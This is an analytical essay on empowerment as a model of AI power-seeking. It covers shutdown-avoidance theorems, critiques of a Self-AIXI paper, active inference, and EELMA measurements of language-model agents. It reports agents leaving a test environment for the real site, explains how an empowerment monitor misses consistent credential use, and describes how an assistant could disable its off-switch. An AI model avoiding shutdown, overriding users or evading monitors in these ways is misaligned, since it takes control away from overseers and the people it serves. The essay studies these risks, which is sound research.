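An empowerment drive comes close to power-seeking on a broad definition. LessWrong's *Power Seeking (AI)*, an entry on an AI safety discussion forum, describes power-seeking agents as ones that try to gain more general ability to control their environment. An agent driven by empowerment does something similar, since it moves to states where its actions can make more of a difference to what it observes. But so does a simulated pole that swings itself upright, which is harmless. People who worry about power-seeking mean agents that gain control at humanity's expense. Most arguments for expecting such agents concern ones that pursue some other goal and need power to achieve it.

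### Power as a means, control as an end

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for Markov decision processes, showing that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power. Many environments where the agent can be shut down have these symmetries, and most reward functions in them make it optimal to keep options open.

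In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork where one path leads to shutdown and the other to a hall with three doors, each with its own ending. A designer assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings. In 18 of the 24 possible assignments, or three-quarters, the best ending is behind one of the doors, so avoiding shutdown is optimal even though the designer never set out to reward survival.

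In the other six cases, the reward-seeking agent shuts itself down. An agent driven only by empowerment would enter the hall in all 24 cases, because its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits there and 0 bits after shutdown, whatever the rewards are. Once in the hall, the reward-seeking agent goes through the best door and gives up its other options, while the empowerment-driven agent stays in the hall if it can.

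This difference matters for controlling the agent. A designer can make the reward-seeking agent accept shutdown by raising the reward for it. If the designer also gives the agent a bonus of w for each bit of empowerment, that reward must exceed the best door's reward by more than 1.58w.

#### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that results like these say less about catastrophe than people assume. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims:

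1. Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
2. Many agents would pursue power.
3. Many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the theorem by Turner and colleagues supports the second claim for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but that the third claim is much stronger.

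He has four further objections to power-seeking theorems in general. They treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning. They assume almost nothing about what designers will choose. Some of the threats they describe may have easy technical fixes. Many of the theorems consider only agents that lack moral understanding or motivation.

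An empowerment drive avoids some of these difficulties. The step from the first claim to the second needs no theorem, because the agent is built to pursue control. The designer's choices are also known, since someone put the drive there. But this makes the threat easier to fix, because the designer could leave the drive out.

The third claim still needs an argument. Empowerment is a logarithm, so doubling the number of reachable outcomes adds 1 bit whether the agent starts with two outcomes or a million. The formula sets no upper limit on empowerment, though the agent's sensors and horizon may. It also gives no weight to other agents' options. When Shah and colleagues joined two pendulums, for instance, the stronger one usually held the weaker one down. The weaker pendulum lost control because the stronger one sought it, though this is a long way from disempowering humanity.

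### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideally intelligent agent has an intrinsic drive that leads it to seek power, even when power brings it no immediate reward.

Their ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised as a theoretical limit on intelligence. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights them by probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI, a later variant, replaces AIXI's exhaustive planning with predictions of its own behaviour. It keeps a mixture of candidate policies, written ζ, and gives more weight to those that predict its actions well.

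Hayashi and Takahashi score Self-AIXI's actions as follows:

```
score(a) = Q(h,a) − λ ln[ π*(a|h) / ζ(a|h) ]
```

Here h is the history so far, Q is the expected reward, and π* is the optimal policy. The second term, called policy regularisation, is meant to pull the mixture towards the optimal policy, and λ sets its strength.

As printed, with a positive λ, the term penalizes rather than rewards actions that the optimal policy takes more often than the mixture does. If the optimal policy takes an action 90% of the time and the mixture takes it 50% of the time, the logarithm is positive and the action loses points. A negative λ, which appears once in the paper's appendix, would correct this. The paper also calls the term an established part of Self-AIXI, although it says that the original version has λ = 0, which removes the term.

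The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that formula, because it uses the average of the log ratio, which is the divergence between the two policies. It has four steps:

1. Write empowerment as a variational bound, with a guesser q that tries to recover a sequence of actions from the history that follows.
2. Let the optimal policy π* stand for the exact answer and the mixture ζ for the guesser. The gap in the bound then becomes the sum of D(π*‖ζ) over the steps, which is the regularisation term.
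3. As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π* and this divergence goes to zero.
4. The bound is therefore at its maximum, so the agent has maximised variational empowerment.

The paper connects this to active inference by showing that variational empowerment, with its sign reversed, appears as a term in a free energy. It contains no experiments, so the claim rests on these steps. The tests below apply the paper's formulas to the earlier examples and are not part of the paper.

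#### Does closing the gap give the agent more control?

Tightening a bound on a quantity improves the estimate without changing the quantity, so a better guesser doesn't make the noisy lever more reliable.

The same applies to states. Suppose Self-AIXI learns that its best action in the T-maze is to take the cheese, which is in a trap. Its mixture then predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, so the divergence is zero, but the agent is in the trap, where its empowerment is also zero. Hayashi and Takahashi write that each reduction in the divergence raises variational empowerment. This is true if the mutual information stays the same, but reducing the divergence gives the agent no reason to move to a state with more options.

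Step 3 also has a gap, because the cited convergence result is about expected reward, and two policies can earn the same reward while acting differently. If two actions are equally good, an optimal policy might always take the first while the mixture chooses between them at random. The agent loses no reward, but the divergence stays at 1 bit.

#### What happens to the maximum?

Step 2 fixes the distribution of actions at the optimal policy, so nothing is left to maximise.

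The difference can be large. The corridor agent that always took the direct route to its goal had 0 bits of mutual information, but its one-step empowerment was 1.58 bits.

Hayashi and Takahashi also use a softer policy, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected reward. With the earlier penalties of 2, 3 and 4 for going right, staying and going left, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the mutual information is 1.20 bits. Multiplying all the penalties by ten reduces it to almost zero. Under this policy, the mutual information reflects how strongly the agent prefers one action, so it is a poor guide to how much the agent could do.

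Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this point more generally. They describe maximising this kind of influence as the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires random actions, which an agent pursuing a goal usually avoids. An agent that gets better at obtaining reward will tend to exercise less of this influence.

#### What can a history reveal about the actions in it?

The guesser in this argument sees the later history, which Hayashi and Takahashi define as containing observations, actions and rewards, so the guesser can read the actions directly from it.

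The exact answer is therefore always certain, and empowerment is the same everywhere, even in a trap. This was also true for a corridor agent whose sensor recorded every action.

Step 2 uses the optimal policy instead of that exact answer. The policy gives the probability of each action *before* the agent takes it, so for a single action, the probabilities with and without the later history are identical. Their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the supposed mutual information is therefore 0 bits in every state.

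For longer sequences, the expression becomes

```
E[ ln( π*(a₁|h) × π*(a₂|h,a₁,o₁) × … / p(a₁,a₂,…|h) ) ]
```

This is positive when observations along the way affect which actions the agent takes later. It measures plasticity rather than empowerment.

The title's claim therefore doesn't follow. Hayashi and Takahashi's limiting result also weakens the case for an intrinsic drive. They say that Self-AIXI ends up performing as well as AIXI, whose only objective is reward, so any power-seeking required for that performance could still be instrumental.

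Their illustration is sounder. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent that considers only that reward may be indifferent, while one that also values empowerment will prefer the region where it has more control. But this describes what happens when a designer adds empowerment to an agent's objective. It doesn't show that a universal agent's objective already includes empowerment.

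### Does minimising free energy mean seeking power?

Some contributors to AI safety forums reach a similar conclusion about active inference without relying on AIXI. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long future does better if it can predict further ahead and carry out its plans more reliably. Those abilities help satisfy almost any preferences. On this view, minimising expected free energy is a formal description of instrumental convergence.

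Expected free energy includes the agent's preferences, which determine the states it seeks. Suppose an agent gives "switched off" a preferred probability of 99% and "switched on" 1%, and can always tell which state it is in. Switching itself off has an expected free energy of 0.01 bits, while staying on has 6.64 bits, so the agent switches itself off. If it preferred to remain off for a thousand years, it might first try to stop anyone from switching it back on. Active inference can describe both agents, so the theory alone doesn't predict which one a designer will get.

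Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, tries to define power itself in these terms. In Hallgren's example, Alice and Bob play chess. Some variables depend on Alice's moves and others on Bob's, and Alice's power is her ability to predict how the board will develop. She would have the most power if she could read Bob's mind. Seeking power then means reducing the unpredictability that comes from the environment, which Hallgren calls environmental variational free energy. The agent's share and the environment's share add up to 1, so when one falls the other rises.

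This treats prediction as if it were control. Reading Bob's mind would help Alice because she could choose her moves accordingly, and knowledge generally raises expected empowerment in the same way. But someone who knows exactly when a timer will switch on a lamp can predict the lamp without being able to affect it. An agent that welded a noisy lever in place would remove all uncertainty about the lever and all of its own control over it.

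Hallgren also says that power-seeking doesn't arise in a fully observable Markov decision process, but Turner and colleagues proved that it does. They use the term differently. An agent that knows its rewards and its environment needs only the best path and gains nothing from spare options, as Hallgren says of a forced checkmate. But for most reward functions, that path still leads through states with many options, such as the hall with three doors. Hallgren offers the idea as an intuition, expects that there are better ways to describe it, and suggests experiments but reports no results.

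In the unreviewed preprint *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) assigns each goal on a list of common instrumental goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. Kapelko classes acquiring resources and avoiding interference as empowerment, and self-preservation as both.

That is weak evidence, because both categories are broad and the sorting is informal. Kapelko concedes that the definition of agency behind it has "rather weak formal grounds". The formula also adds empowerment to a loss that the agent minimises, so unless empowerment has a negative weight, the agent would try to *reduce* its own control.

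### Measuring empowerment in language models

Better evidence would come from measuring how much control real agents acquire. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, a method for estimating this from transcripts of what an agent saw and did.

The method estimates *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between an action and a randomly chosen later state when the agent acts as it normally does. It doesn't search for the distribution of actions that would maximise this. The estimate takes three steps:

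1. A language encoder turns observations and actions into lists of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
2. One network learns to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys when it knows only the current observation. Another learns to do the same when it also knows the action.
3. The difference between their scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

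Song and colleagues first tried this on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values. Their estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Without an instruction to reason step by step, the agents' effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and their average rewards fell too.

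Rewording the observations was a harder test, and its results are difficult to reconcile. The typical error for the reworded puzzle is 0.127 bits in the main results, but the appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits when the true value is 0.295 bits.

They then applied EELMA to two more realistic environments. WebArena contains working copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum, and τ-bench simulates customer service with software tools. The models, which included GPT-4o and o3, were no longer recent in 2026. In three of WebArena's four domains, empowerment rose with reward (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). In the shopping domain the two had no clear relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than navigating the site.

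Two other results show how the estimate can mislead. On the copy of Reddit, one model left the test environment in about 40% of its attempts, mostly for the real Reddit. It failed many of its tasks, but the variety of pages it reached raised its estimated empowerment. In the retail part of τ-bench, small models invented invalid tool calls that produced many different error messages, which also counted as influence. All the models passed only 3% to 7% of the retail tasks.

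#### Passwords and power-seeking

Song and colleagues tested a case closer to power-seeking by removing the automatic login from a shop's administration site. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA's estimates averaged 0.154 bits for typing a valid password and −0.112 bits for an invalid one. (True mutual information can't be negative, but an estimate can.) EELMA had no prior information that passwords mattered, so a developer could use it to flag moments when an agent gains access.

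Song and colleagues warn that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. In this experiment, the agent had to log in to do its assigned task, but its empowerment score would have been just as high if it had broken in for its own reasons.

The measure can also miss power-seeking, because it depends on variation in what the agent does. If a model always typed the right password on reaching the login page, knowing its action there wouldn't improve an observer's predictions, so its effective empowerment on that page would be 0 bits. A monitor using this measure is therefore more likely to notice an agent that gains access occasionally than one that does so every time. Original empowerment avoids this problem because it counts what the agent *could* do, but calculating it requires a model of actions the agent hasn't taken.

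### Making other people's empowerment the goal

If the danger is an agent that seeks control for itself, a designer could have it seek control for people instead. Contributors to AI safety forums have debated at length a proposal to make this almost the entire objective of an AI system.

The case for building systems that empower people rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any long-term goal. If so, a system that gives people more power will serve their long-term goals without having to learn what those are. This would avoid a hard problem, since people's values are complicated and they can't fully describe them. Proponents accept that the argument covers only the long term, and suggest that the system learn people's short-term wishes separately.

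Researchers have tried smaller versions, some of which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues survey. Salge and Polani proposed keeping a person's empowerment high as part of a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics, and Du and colleagues added a stand-in for human empowerment to an assistant's reward. One of their assistants helped people land a simulated spacecraft, but when the weight on empowerment was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground.

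#### People want things besides options

The hovering spacecraft illustrates the main objection, which is that people often give up options on purpose. A tourist boards a submarine, a protester chains herself to a tree, and most people eventually spend some of their savings. An assistant that aimed only to maximize people's empowerment would discourage all of these.

Proponents reply that the spacecraft's horizon was too short, and that landing would score higher if the calculation included running out of fuel and the years of life after a safe landing. That may be right for the spacecraft, but a longer horizon makes other cases worse, since money saved for longer usually buys more options. Someone has to decide when people may start spending, because empowerment doesn't determine that.

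Critics also worry that the system would change people instead of their circumstances, for example by making them want more power. The original measure gives it no reason to do that, because the measure doesn't depend on what people want. An assistant that maximised people's *effective* empowerment might change them, since it could raise its score by making them behave more randomly.

#### From options to goals

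An alternative is to measure power by the goals people could attain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take such a measure from Heitzig and Potham. For each goal g on a list, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. Individual power combines these:

```
individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)ʳ,   with r at least 1
```

With r = 2, four goals certain to succeed give 2 bits. Four goals that each have a 50% chance give 0 bits, the same as a single certain goal, because this exponent gives more weight to reliable success. The arrangement with the useless switches, which scored highest on empowerment, leaves every C(g) at zero, so individual power takes its lowest possible value.

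The main theorem connects the two measures through *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer could learn about someone's goal from what happens:

```
floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence exercised ≤ empowerment
```

A person who can reliably attain different goals will produce different outcomes depending on which goal they have, so the outcomes must carry some information about the goal. The goal can affect the outcomes only through the person's actions, which gives the second inequality. The third holds because empowerment is the most influence any behaviour could have on the outcomes.

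None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Suppose a person has two possible goals and succeeds 90% of the time with either. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, and individual power guarantees that it is at least 0.53 bits. If someone swaps the controls, so that pursuing one goal brings about the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits but the person never succeeds. Empowerment doesn't change either, just as it is at its maximum for a lever that always does the opposite. An assistant therefore can't infer from a high value of either measure that people are getting what they want.

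In the randomly generated environments, empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state only 57.8% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim any of the three measures would be a safe objective. An assistant that maximised individual power would need a good model of how people behave, and it could exploit the choice of goals on the list. Claude, a language model, drafted the text and carried out the derivations, and the authors then revised and checked both.

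Helping one person can also harm another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of the environments, depending on the setting.

Even an assistant that served everyone would have instrumental reasons to gain power, since more resources would let it give people more options. It would also have little reason to preserve their ability to stop it. If a person can bring about 1,000 different outcomes, and one of them is switching the assistant off, losing that outcome reduces the person's empowerment by only about 0.001 bits. The assistant could disable the switch and add two trivial options, and the person's measured empowerment would rise. Individual power has a similar weakness if switching off the assistant is just one goal on a long list.
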